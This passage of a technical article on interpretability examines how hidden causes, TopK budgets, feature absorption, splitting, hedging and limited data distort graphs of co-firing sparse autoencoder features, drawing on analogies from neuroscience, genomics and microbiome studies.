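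A dedicated topic feature also helps less if it misses some of the topic's tokens. Suppose T's feature fires on 80% of the topic's tokens and never elsewhere, perhaps because more specific features have absorbed the rest. Holding it fixed lowers the partial correlation of A and B from 0.39 to 0.12, rather than to 0. On the 92% of tokens where the topic feature does not fire, the odds ratio of A and B is 23, slightly higher than the 20 across all tokens.

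### Holding too much fixed

Conditioning can also remove links that we want to keep. On single tokens, holding a general weekday feature fixed shows that the Monday and Tuesday features exclude each other. In longer windows, the day features may fire together instead, and conditioning can then remove the links that identify them as a group.

Suppose 10% of windows come from timetables and diaries. Each of seven day features fires with probability 0.5 in these windows and 0.01 in the others, independently of the rest. Each pair of day features then has a correlation of 0.39. If a general weekday feature fires in exactly the timetable and diary windows, it serves as T, and both the partial correlation and the Ising coupling of each pair are zero. All 21 links among the day features disappear, leaving only the seven links between them and the general feature.

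Community detection may still keep these eight features together, since they form a star around the general weekday feature. But if an analyst deletes general features from the finished graph because they link to so many others, the seven day features will have no connections left. If the analyst instead removes the weekday feature before fitting, each pair of days keeps a partial correlation of 0.13. The star scores only 0.25 on the signed cohesion that Bhalla and colleagues use, because only seven of its 28 pairs have a positive coupling, even though all eight features tend to fire in the same windows.

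Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose feature A and its near-copy A′ have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with feature B. The partial correlation between A and B with A′ held fixed is only 0.09, and the same is true of A′ and B with A held fixed, so B may appear unrelated to both. A larger dictionary can therefore miss a link that a smaller one showed, because it has two near-identical features where the smaller one had one.

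One remedy is to hold fixed only features that track broad topics, leaving out any that might belong to the group. But this requires deciding in advance which features are topics, and a main reason for conditioning on everything was to avoid that decision. Holding more features fixed can also create a statistical link between two independent causes of the same feature, as in the earlier example with two topics.

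### What neuroscientists have learned about unrecorded inputs

Neuroscientists have worked on hidden causes for longer, because their recordings usually cover a tiny fraction of the cells in a circuit. They can also test their methods on simulated networks where they know every connection.

In *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010) studied model neurons that do not influence each other. Each neuron fires when its input is above zero, and the inputs are correlated Gaussian variables. SAE features work in much the same way, since they are all computed from the same activation vector.

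When every neuron fired 10% of the time and every pair had a correlation of 0.1, an Ising model captured 98.7% of the structure in a group of five neurons, as measured by the score $G$ that earlier studies used to judge pairwise models. A small group can therefore score almost perfectly even if there are no interactions at all. For very large populations with the same firing rate and correlation, the score was only 57%.

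In the common-input model by Macke and colleagues, the third-order term was slightly negative, so it made triple firings less likely rather than more likely. Similarly, if we add a third feature C to the one-topic example and leave T unmeasured, the log odds ratio of A and B is 3.2 when C is off but only 0.5 when C is on. Once C has fired, the topic is probably present, so knowing whether A fired adds little information about B.

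A common input is easier to see in the number of units active at once. For 100 neurons firing 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.25, Macke and colleagues found that complete silence was the most likely state. The matching Ising model instead had two peaks, one at low activity and one at high. For a group of SAE features, comparing the number active at once with the Ising model's prediction is a similar check that takes little compute. A mismatch would show that the Ising model is wrong, and common input would be one possible reason.

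#### Signals that pass through hidden neurons

Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived what happens when recorded neurons can influence each other through unrecorded ones. The apparent effect of neuron $r'$ on neuron $r$ is approximately

$$J^{\text{eff}}_{r,r'} = J_{r,r'} + \sum_{h,h'} J_{r,h}\,\Gamma_{h,h'}\,J_{h',r'}$$

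The first term is the true connection. In the second, $r'$ affects a hidden neuron $h'$, the effect spreads through the hidden network to $h$, as described by $\Gamma$, and $h$ affects $r$. As in the Gaussian case, the hidden variables add a correction to the true links.

The size of this correction depends on how connection strengths scale with network size. In random networks whose connections weakened in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, the hidden neurons had almost no effect. When connections weakened only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which fits some experiments on cultured tissue better, the typical error reached about half the typical true connection strength if few neurons were recorded.

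In the second case, the error depends on the fraction of neurons recorded, not the number. It is approximately proportional to the square root of the unrecorded fraction, so recording half of the neurons instead of a tenth reduces the error by only about a quarter.

Brinkman and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 neurons with only 20% of the possible connections, but the apparent connections among three recorded neurons were not sparse. They also built two small circuits with different hidden wiring and almost identical apparent connections. A set of measured links may therefore fit several explanations about equally well.

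The 50% figure does not transfer to SAE features because the formula omits the effect of shared drivers, which are the main source of dependence between features on the same token. The formula counts only routes by which one recorded neuron can send a signal to another, and it neglects fluctuations in the hidden neurons. A hidden neuron that only drives two recorded ones therefore adds nothing to it.

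#### Errors that remain when every cell is recorded

Measuring everything would not fully solve the problem. Das and Fiete simulated neurons arranged in a ring, varying the strength of the connections but keeping their pattern the same (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). When the connections were strong, a wide range of inference methods found links between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

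According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), inference can produce false connections even in fully observed systems with unlimited data if the statistical model differs from the process that generated the data. The false partial correlation in the earlier example with two overlapping topics is a small case of this failure. The lab found that errors are worst among strongly correlated variables. Members of the same functional group are often strongly correlated.

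Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network's activity and recording while it recovers. With enough such data, simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings.

#### Adding a term for the hidden cause

One could instead include the unrecorded influence in the model. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* by predicting each neuron's activity from the stimulus, the other recorded neurons and a few hidden variables. In simulations with positively correlated hidden influences, a model without the hidden variables overestimated the links between neurons and underestimated the effect of the stimulus.

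Adding the hidden variables left the errors about as large as before unless the researchers first decided which links and stimulus effects were zero. An L1 penalty during fitting did not solve the problem. Different combinations of links and hidden influences fit the data equally well, so the data could not determine which was right. When the researchers supplied the correct set of non-zero links and stimulus effects, the errors fell by about a factor of ten. A set estimated from the data worked nearly as well.

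Sachdeva and colleagues started the fitting procedure from 30 different points, including points spread across the whole range of equally good solutions, and it kept returning to nearly the same incorrect estimates. Agreement between repeated fits is therefore weak evidence that a graph is free of hidden causes. This also applies to graphs of SAE features, where much of the evidence for links has come from their stability under resampling.

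In real recordings from 106 units in macaque visual cortex and 128 channels in rat auditory cortex, the fuller model with selected links gave larger stimulus effects, as in the simulations. But the estimated links between units also became larger on the whole, whereas in the simulations they had been too large to begin with. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that this is because the real data contained negative as well as positive correlations. The direction of the error therefore depends on the hidden cause, so we can't correct it just by lowering every link estimate.

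### Mixed samples in gene networks

Geneticists build co-expression networks by correlating the activity of genes across samples, often one per person or animal, and then look for communities of genes that may share a function. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, list several reasons why two genes may be correlated. A single protein may regulate both, which is the kind of relation geneticists hope to find. But both genes may also respond to temperature or age, when the sampled individuals differ in these. Laboratory procedures can also create correlations, often for reasons nobody can identify.

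A mixture of cell types has a similar effect. Suppose two genes are active only in one type of cell, and the share of that type varies between tissue samples with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each gene's measured level rises by one unit per percentage point and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 units, the measured levels have a correlation of 0.8, even though the genes may be independent within individual cells.

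A text corpus is also a mixture. Source code, forum posts and scientific papers contain different features in different proportions, much as tissue samples contain different cells. Web pages processed by the same software may share formatting errors, much like laboratory effects. Some of these causes are easier to handle in text than in tissue because a document's source is often known. An analyst can fit a separate graph for each source, or keep only the links that appear in several sources. Geneticists similarly check whether correlations differ between patients and healthy controls.

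If the causes are unknown, one can subtract the first few principal components from the data before building the network, since broad causes usually account for much of the variance. In a group of 100 equally correlated features, removing the component they share leaves correlations of about −0.01. But this method can also remove the component shared by a genuine functional group. In a group of three equally correlated features, this leaves correlations of −0.5, so features that fire together appear to exclude each other.

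### Estimating direct links and hidden causes together

Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose estimating both parts of the observed precision matrix at once. Their method looks for a sparse matrix $S$ of direct links and a low-rank matrix $L$ for the hidden causes:

$$\min_{S,\,L}\; -\log\det(S-L) + \operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma\,(S-L)\big) + \lambda\big(\gamma\,\|S\|_1 + \operatorname{tr}L\big)$$

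Here $S - L$ must be positive definite and $L$ must have no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms are the same as in the graphical lasso. The penalty $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the absolute entries of $S$, favours few direct links. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, and penalising it pushes small ones to zero, which favours few hidden causes. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

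Nussbaum and Giesen apply the same idea to on/off data by replacing the Gaussian likelihood with that of an Ising model whose coupling matrix is $S + L$. The sign changes because a positive coupling corresponds to a negative entry in the precision matrix.

Proofs for both methods show that they recover the right pattern of direct links and the right number of hidden causes, given enough data. The proofs require three main conditions. Each variable can have only a few direct links, since a densely linked set could be mistaken for the effect of a hidden cause. Each hidden cause must have its effects spread over many variables, or it could be mistaken for direct links. Every true link and hidden cause must also be strong enough to distinguish from noise.

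The second condition is a serious obstacle for functional groups. Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, points out that a hidden cause affecting only a few variables produces a matrix that is both sparse and low-rank. The matrix could belong to either part, and no amount of data can resolve the ambiguity. He suggests measuring this risk by the "spikiness" of $L$, which has a minimum of 1 when all entries are equal and is highest when only one entry is nonzero. For a cause that affects $k$ of $m$ features equally, the spikiness is $m/k$. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, a topic that drives 3,000 features has a spikiness of about 11, while a concept that drives seven has a spikiness of nearly 4,700.

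In practice, the penalties decide. Suppose $k$ features all have the same coupling $a$ with one another. Treating these as direct links adds $\gamma k(k-1)a$ to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Treating them as one hidden cause adds $ka$, plus up to $\gamma k a$ for adjusting the diagonal of $S$. The hidden cause therefore has the lower penalty once

$$k > 2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the method would assign an evenly linked group of 11 features to $S$ and one of 13 to $L$, even if both groups arose in the same way. The split meant to separate direct links from hidden causes would then separate groups by size. This can still be useful, since topics tend to affect more features than single concepts do, but $\gamma$ should be reported along with the groups. $L$ should also be inspected before it is discarded, because it may contain the larger concept families.

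Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of hidden causes produce the same $L$, so $L$ alone does not determine the groups. The method can estimate the number of causes, but assigning features to them requires a further assumption, such as that each cause affects few features. That assumption conflicts with the method's requirement that each cause's effects be spread across many features.

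The method also needs much more data than fitting an ordinary sparse graph. Wainwright notes that for Gaussian variables without hidden causes, the number of samples needed grows with the number of links per variable and only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The proof by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which allows hidden causes, requires samples in proportion to the number of variables. Wainwright asks whether a sharper analysis could reduce this. For on/off data, Nussbaum and Giesen require slightly more, in proportion to $m \ln m$, which is about 340,000 for a dictionary of $m = 32{,}768$ features. This figure must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem and may be large.

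Their proof also uses the full Ising likelihood, which is impossible to calculate for a large dictionary. They expect pseudo-likelihood to behave similarly, but its known guarantees are much weaker, and they did not test their estimator in experiments. The method is therefore most trustworthy for removing the influence of a few broad causes, such as document type, from a moderate number of SAE features, and least trustworthy for deciding whether a handful of features are linked directly or through a narrow concept they share.

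## Dependence created by the dictionary itself

Like hidden causes in the text, the SAE itself creates dependence between features that can produce misleading links. It limits how many features can fire, divides concepts among features in ways that depend on its size, and sometimes blends two concepts into one feature. A graph of features can therefore contain links that come from the SAE rather than the language model, and lack links that the language model would justify.

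### A fixed number of active features

Under exact TopK, $k$ of the $m$ features are active on every token, so the on/off states $s_i$ always add up to $k$. A constant has zero covariance with everything, which means that for any feature $i$

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(s_i,s_j) = -\operatorname{Var}(s_i)$$

Each feature's covariances with the others must add up to minus its own variance, whatever the language model computes. If the features are interchangeable, all $m-1$ covariances are equal, and dividing by the variance gives the correlation of every pair:

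$$r = -\frac{1}{m-1}$$

With four features and $k=2$, there are six equally likely patterns. Each feature is on in half of them, but any two are on together in only one, so their correlation is −1/3. With 32,768 features, the correlation is about −0.00003. Shrinking the standard error to that size would take roughly a billion independent tokens, so the effect is too small to notice in a table of raw correlations.

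The same constraint has a much larger effect when we condition on the other features. Once we know the states of the other $m-2$ features, we know how many of the $k$ places remain for features $i$ and $j$. If one place remains, exactly one of the two is on. If none or two remain, neither feature can vary. The residuals of $i$ and $j$ are therefore opposites, so the partial correlation is −1 for every pair, related or not. In practice, the calculation fails because the covariance matrix has no inverse.

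### Why every firing pattern must be possible

Bhalla and colleagues cite a theorem that a zero coupling in the Ising model implies conditional independence, provided that every on/off pattern has a positive probability. TopK violates this condition because it allows only patterns with exactly $k$ features on.

Without the condition, the couplings no longer have unique values. Choose any number $b_i$ for each feature and change the parameters as follows:

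$$J_{ij} \to J_{ij} + b_i + b_j, \qquad h_i \to h_i - b_i\,(2k-m)$$

Since the $u_i$ always add up to $2k-m$ under TopK, the two changes cancel, and the relative probabilities of the allowed patterns stay the same. In the four-feature example, setting every coupling to 0 or every coupling to 5 describes the data equally well. A zero for one pair therefore has no meaning by itself. Only certain comparisons are unaffected by these changes, such as $J_{ab}-J_{ac}-J_{db}+J_{dc}$, in which all the $b$ terms drop out.

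An ordinary Ising model also gives some probability to the forbidden patterns, so it would need couplings that grow without limit to match TopK data exactly. An L1 penalty prevents this growth, but it also hides most of the constraint's effect. By the earlier rule for when a coupling first appears, the average TopK covariance would produce one only once the penalty falls to about $2\times10^{-7}$. Two features that fire 200 times in a million tokens, always together, get a coupling at a penalty more than 3,000 times higher. With a realistic penalty, the TopK budget itself should produce few visible links in a large dictionary.

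### Crowded tokens and the choice of activation rule

The effect on some pairs of features can be much larger than the average of −0.00003, because features do not all compete equally. Suppose features A and B each have a pre-activation of 3 on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. On half of all tokens, so many features are strong that a feature needs a pre-activation of 4 to be among the top $k$. On the other half, 2 is enough. A and B then each fire on 5% of tokens and fire together on 0.5%, twice as often as expected by chance. Their correlation is 0.05, although nothing in the language model relates them.

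Here the crowding of the token acts as a common input. It makes weak features appear to belong together and links them negatively to the strong features that displace them. The sparsity penalty protects less against this because the correlation is more than a thousand times larger than the average one.

BatchTopK spreads the budget over a batch. With the 16,384 tokens per batch that Bhalla and colleagues used, about 537 million entries share one constraint, and the average correlation for interchangeable entries is about $-2\times10^{-9}$. The cutoff is also the same for all tokens in the batch, so a token with many strong features can keep more of them. The fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK after training removes competition entirely. In the example, with a threshold of 2, A and B would both fire on 10% of tokens and be uncorrelated. The budget problem therefore applies to the artificial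 test with 48 shapes, which used TopK, but much less to the search in Llama-3.1-8B, which used a BatchTopK SAE.

A threshold does not fully restore the theorem's condition. The encoder computes 32,768 pre-activations from only 4,096 numbers, and each threshold divides activation space along a flat boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, 32,768 such boundaries create at most about $10^{5360}$ regions, so at most that many of the roughly $10^{9864}$ conceivable firing patterns can occur. For example, two features with opposite encoder rows and positive thresholds can never fire together. Within a small set of features, though, every pattern may well be possible.

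### Constant sums in microbiome data

Biologists who study bacterial communities face a similar problem. A sequencing machine returns a limited number of reads per sample, so the counts show each species' share rather than its absolute abundance. Suppose three species are equally abundant and one doubles. The shares of the other two fall from 33% to 25%, so they seem to decline together although neither has changed.

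Kurtz, Müller and colleagues (2015) address this in *Sparse and Compositionally Robust Inference of Microbial Ecological Networks*. They replace each count $x_i$ with its centred log-ratio, the logarithm of the count divided by the geometric mean of all the counts in the sample:

$$\log\frac{x_i}{(x_1 x_2\cdots x_m)^{1/m}}$$

Multiplying every count by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so it does not depend on the total count. The next step is to apply the graphical lasso or nodewise regression to the transformed data. The transformed values must sum to zero, but the effect of this constraint on each pair becomes small when there are many species, as it does for TopK.

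The remedy does not transfer directly to SAE codes, because TopK fixes the number of active features, not the sum of their activations. The remedy also takes logarithms, which require positive numbers. Microbiome analysts add a small constant to the zeros, but 99.8% of the entries in a code with 64 active features are zeros, so the geometric mean would mostly reflect the constant. Replacing TopK with a threshold is simpler and removes the cause of the dependence.

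### When a general feature falls silent

Absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does, can remove or reverse the correlation between two closely related features. Suppose a general concept is present on 2% of tokens and a specific case of it on 0.2%. If each concept has an accurate feature, the specific feature never fires without the general one, and their phi is 0.31. If the specific feature absorbs all the shared tokens, the two never fire together and their phi is −0.006, so a search for features that fire together would miss the pair.

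Absorption is often only partial. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on text embeddings and followed the feature for the initial letter "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, it fired on 88% to 100% of the inputs in each of four subgroups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, three of the subgroups had their own features. The general feature still fired on all the "ah" inputs, but on only 24% to 39% of the inputs in each of the other three subgroups.

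If the general feature fired on 24% of the specific feature's tokens, the link in the earlier example would still be positive, because that is 13 times its rate on tokens overall. But among tokens where the general concept is present, the general feature would fire on only 24% of the specific feature's tokens and on all the others, so the association would be strongly negative. The sign therefore depends on whether the analysis holds fixed some other feature that tracks the general concept. A negative coupling between a parent and its child could easily be mistaken for the kind of exclusion found between Monday and Tuesday.

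In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both this hard form of absorption and a continuous, soft form in SAEs trained on visual data. Both forms damaged the hierarchies built from the features. If the general feature only weakens when the specific one fires, on/off data will miss the change, but a correlation of activation strengths may show it.

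Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect these effects. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that in an ideal dictionary trained with a penalty on total activation, no feature fires only when another feature with a different direction is active. A "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature does would break this rule. Splitting satisfies the rule by replacing "dog" with separate breed features, and absorption satisfies it by turning "dog" into "dogs other than labradors". Both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also derives absorption from hierarchical concepts and argues that it persists even with careful training.

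In a GPT-2 SAE with about 3,700 features, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words, which rarely fires on English text, fired throughout French text, including every time a grammatical feature fired. Building a graph from text unlike the SAE's training data can therefore introduce parent–child links that would not appear with text like the training data.

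Even so, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from an SAE with 131,072 features, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. These pairs are compatible with the rule if the children sometimes fire without their parents, since the rule excludes only strict containment. The rule also assumes a penalty on activations, whereas these SAEs used TopK.

A strong sparsity penalty can also cause the specific features to disappear instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) compares two ways of encoding $n$ related concepts that are present together. A separate feature for each concept preserves its individual detail, which has size $\alpha$. A single family feature loses a total of $n\alpha^2$ in reconstruction but saves the penalty $\lambda$ on $n-1$ active features. The single feature is the cheaper code when

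$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two concepts and 0.31 with five. The group then does not appear in the graph because it has collapsed into one node.

### How splitting divides a link

Near-duplicate features that fire together can hide each other's link to a third feature, as an earlier example showed. Splitting a feature usually divides the link among its parts instead, because the parts rarely fire together.

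Suppose features A and B each fire on 2,000 of a million tokens and fire together on 1,000. A larger dictionary splits A into four features that fire on 500 tokens each, never together, and each shares 250 tokens with B:

| | Before the split | Each part, after an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firings with B | 1,000 | 250 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PMI | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial correlation with B, other parts held fixed | – | 0.28 |

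Phi falls with the square root of the number of parts. A graph that keeps only links with phi above 0.3 would lose B's connection to A, even though the language model and the text are the same. PMI does not change, but each estimate now uses a quarter of the joint firings. Conditioning on the other parts does not remove the link, because the parts never fire together and so cannot serve as proxies for one another.

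If the split instead follows B, one part might fire on the 1,000 tokens that A shares with B and the other on the remaining 1,000. The first half of the concept then looks closely tied to B, with a phi of 0.71, and the second looks unrelated to it, with a phi of −0.001.

Splitting may be partly avoidable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that the general feature for "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. Their smaller SAEs used 32 or 64 active features and the two largest used 128. When the smaller SAEs also used 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

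### When one feature mixes two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features also blends correlated concepts into single features. Its simplest experiment used an SAE with one feature and two concepts with perpendicular directions. The first concept was present in 25% of samples, and the second in a fifth of those and no others. The learned direction was mainly that of the first concept, with a component of the second about a quarter as large. Tilting the direction toward the second concept reduces the reconstruction error when both concepts are present by more than it increases the error when only the first is.

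The feature represented only the first concept when the two concepts were independent, but it also included a negative component of the second when they were negatively correlated. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only for some positively correlated concepts.

Narrower dictionaries have more hedging but less absorption. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one SAE, adding a feature for style sheets in web pages removed part of that concept from a feature for the "rel" attribute, which pages use to link to style sheets.

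Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same kind of mixing in SAEs with enough features but too few active at once. They simulated five concepts, with two present on average, and correlated the first with each of the other four. An SAE that averaged 2 active features recovered all five. One that averaged 1.8 mixed the first concept into the features for the other four, with the same sign as the correlation, even though its training started from the correct solution.

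Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has learned the correct features. In a larger simulation with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Training to reduce this error therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, but less uniformly, and many features remain correct.

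Mixing affects firing statistics as well as directions. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when present, and the feature for concept A also has a component of 0.25 for concept B in its encoder row. With a threshold of 0.2, the feature fires whenever B is present, even without A. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires only when A is present, but its activation rises from 1 to 1.25 when B is also present. If the component is −0.25 and the threshold is 0.8, the feature never fires when B is present, even if A is too. A moderate association between concepts can therefore become a strong one between features, and a tendency not to occur together can become complete exclusion. Holding other features fixed does not correct the error, because it is already in the recorded activations.

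Mixing could also explain part of the agreement that Li and colleagues found between co-occurrence and decoder directions. If an SAE adds a little of each concept to the features for correlated concepts, the features' decoder directions become similar even when the language model's own directions for those concepts are not.

Many SAEs in use may have this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b detected known concepts best with about 200 active features, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The SAE in which Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups has 64 active features. It was trained on a larger model and a different layer, so the figure of 200 may not apply, but the couplings could partly reflect mixed features. The right number is also uncertain within a single SAE. At 750 active features, some features appeared to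 fire too often and others still too rarely.

### How much co-occurrence recovery tolerates

If two concepts always appear together, no SAE can separate them, so there will be no pair of features to link. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, excludes this case by assumption. Other theories differ greatly in how much partial co-occurrence they allow.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest condition on how often concepts occur together. Its proof that the data determine the concepts requires that, for every pair, the share of one concept's tokens on which the other is also present be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of concepts. In simulations with 256 concepts, where this limit is about 0.06, the paper's training method recovered far fewer concepts as the largest share approached the limit.

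With 32,768 concepts, the limit would be 0.0055. Two concepts that each appear on half of the other's tokens exceed it by a factor of 90. A concept that appears on 30% of all tokens violates the condition with almost every other concept, even if it is independent of them. Real text therefore falls well outside this guarantee, but recovery may still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

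The theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg is more permissive. It requires only that each concept be absent from some fixed fraction of any other concept's tokens, so two concepts may overlap on 90% of them. But it also assumes that training gets close to the best possible loss and uses the right number of active features, and the simulations of hedging found problems with these assumptions. The theory guarantees recovery only for common concepts. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-2}$, the number of guaranteed concepts grows with the square root of the dictionary size. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of concepts than the theory guarantees. Rare features are still the least trustworthy part of a dictionary, and most members of small groups are rare.

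### Checking whether the dictionary made the link

One can measure the effect of competition in a TopK SAE without training anything by shuffling the pre-activations of each feature in a proposed group separately across tokens, leaving all other features in place, and applying TopK again. The shuffling destroys any relation within the group, so any remaining association comes from competition. In the example of crowded tokens, this test would return the false correlation of 0.05. Shuffling the final activations, as in the null trials described earlier, would remove that correlation too and so would not detect it. Running the same SAE with a fixed threshold instead of TopK also shows which links depend on TopK.

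The weights help identify absorption. According to Chanin and colleagues, a general feature that has lost tokens to a specific one has a negative component of the specific concept in its encoder row but not in its decoder direction. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. If two features have a negative link and only the encoder shows this pattern, they are probably a parent and child rather than two alternatives.

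Refitting the graph on another SAE is a stronger test if the second SAE does not share the first one's biases. Two TopK SAEs of the same size could agree because both absorb the same tokens. Changing the width is more informative, since hedging and absorption then move in opposite directions. Varying the number of active features, for instance across 64, 128 and 256, also helps. A link that keeps its sign across these changes is less likely to come from the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, are a useful contrast because they reduce absorption, though Chanin and colleagues found that they increase hedging.

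Not every feature will have a counterpart in the second SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. If matches were independent, both features in a link would have a match about half the time. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Changing only the random starting point also affects which features match. In comparisons on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues found TopK less consistent across starting points than either of the two other training methods they tested. It is therefore better to check whether the second SAE has a group that fires on the same tokens than to look for each link separately.

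To test whether the text and the SAE alone could produce a group, researchers can give the language model random weights, train an SAE of the same design on its activations for the same text, and rebuild the graph. The random model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which words it reads, so words that occur together can produce features that fire together. If a similar group appears in both graphs, the text and the SAE are enough to explain it. A group that appears only with the trained weights depends on something the model learned, although the SAE may still have distorted its links.

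## How much data the estimates need

Two graphs of the same features can also disagree because there was too little text to measure the links between features. Even a million tokens may be too few for two rare features. Almost all the evidence about their link comes from comparing the number of tokens on which both fire with the number expected by chance, and both numbers can be small.

### Counting co-activations

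If features $i$ and $j$ fire independently, their expected number of co-activations in $N$ tokens is

$$\mu_{ij} = N\,p_i\,p_j$$

If two features fire independently and each fires on one token in 1,000, they should fire together about once in a million tokens. If each fires on one token in 10,000, they should fire together about once in 100 million tokens.

The standard error of a log odds ratio depends on all four cells of the pair's table:

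$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{11}}+\frac{1}{n_{10}}+\frac{1}{n_{01}}+\frac{1}{n_{00}}}$$

The smallest count contributes most to the standard error of the log odds ratio, and for rare features this is nearly always the number of co-activations, $n_{11}$. If two features each fire 1,000 times in a million tokens and ten of those firings coincide, $1/n_{11}$ is 0.1 and the reciprocals of the other three counts add up to 0.002. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.32, so a 95% interval runs from about half the estimated odds ratio to about twice it. Halving the standard error takes about four times as much text.

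Strong positive links are still easy to detect because strongly linked features co-activate often. A dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million pairs, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests, requires a p-value below about $9\times10^{-11}$ for each pair. Even so, two features that each fire 1,000 times in a million tokens need only 13 co-activations to meet this threshold, and two that each fire 100 times need only five.

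Conditional estimates can need much more text than this. In a linear regression, the variance of a coefficient is proportional to $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of that predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. If a feature has a near-copy with a correlation of 0.95, this factor is at least 10, so estimating the feature's coefficient takes at least ten times as many tokens as it would without the copy.

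### Why exclusion takes more text

Showing that two features avoid each other is harder, because the evidence is an absence. If $\mu$ co-activations are expected by chance, the probability of seeing none is about $e^{-\mu}$. For this to pass the Bonferroni threshold,

$$\mu > \ln\frac{537{,}000{,}000}{0.05} \approx 23$$

The required number of tokens grows with the inverse square of the firing rate:

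| Firing rate of both features | Tokens per chance co-activation | Tokens to show exclusion, one pair chosen in advance | Tokens to show exclusion, all pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 512 | 262,000 | 785,000 | 6.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 23 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 300 million | 2.3 billion |

The earlier figure of 3.3 million tokens for features at the average rate of 1 in 512 came from the extended BIC, which is less strict than Bonferroni.

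These figures also assume that the features never fire together. One accidental co-activation raises the requirement from 23 expected co-activations to 26. If the features fire together half as often as chance predicts, the requirement rises to about 135.

Bhalla and colleagues expect strong negative couplings between features that cover different parts of a concept. But if two independent features each fire on one token in 1,000, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no co-activations. Finding none is therefore weak evidence of exclusion, and a sparsity penalty will normally set the coupling to zero. As a result, a concept that the SAE has divided among rare, exclusive features can appear in the graph as unconnected nodes. Even the 500 million tokens used to train the Llama SAE would be enough to detect exclusion only between features that each fire more than about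 once in 4,650 tokens.

More text does not fully solve the problem, because exclusion alone does not show that two features are alternatives. With enough tokens, the Monday and semicolon features would also pass the test.

### Testing exclusion with less text

Restricting the test to contexts where either feature could fire helps with both problems. Suppose a general weekday feature fires on a fraction $q$ of tokens, and the features for individual days fire only on those tokens. If two day features were independent within those tokens, they would co-activate about $N p_i p_j / q$ times. If each of the seven day features fires on one token in 1,000, $q$ is 0.007, so a million tokens should contain 143 chance co-activations of a pair instead of one. About 160,000 tokens are then enough to show exclusion, compared with 23 million without the weekday feature. For day features ten times rarer,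 the number of tokens needed falls from 2.3 billion to 1.6 million.

Conditional methods have this advantage over plain counts only if the dictionary has a feature that marks the slot and the estimator keeps the pair as a candidate long enough to test it.

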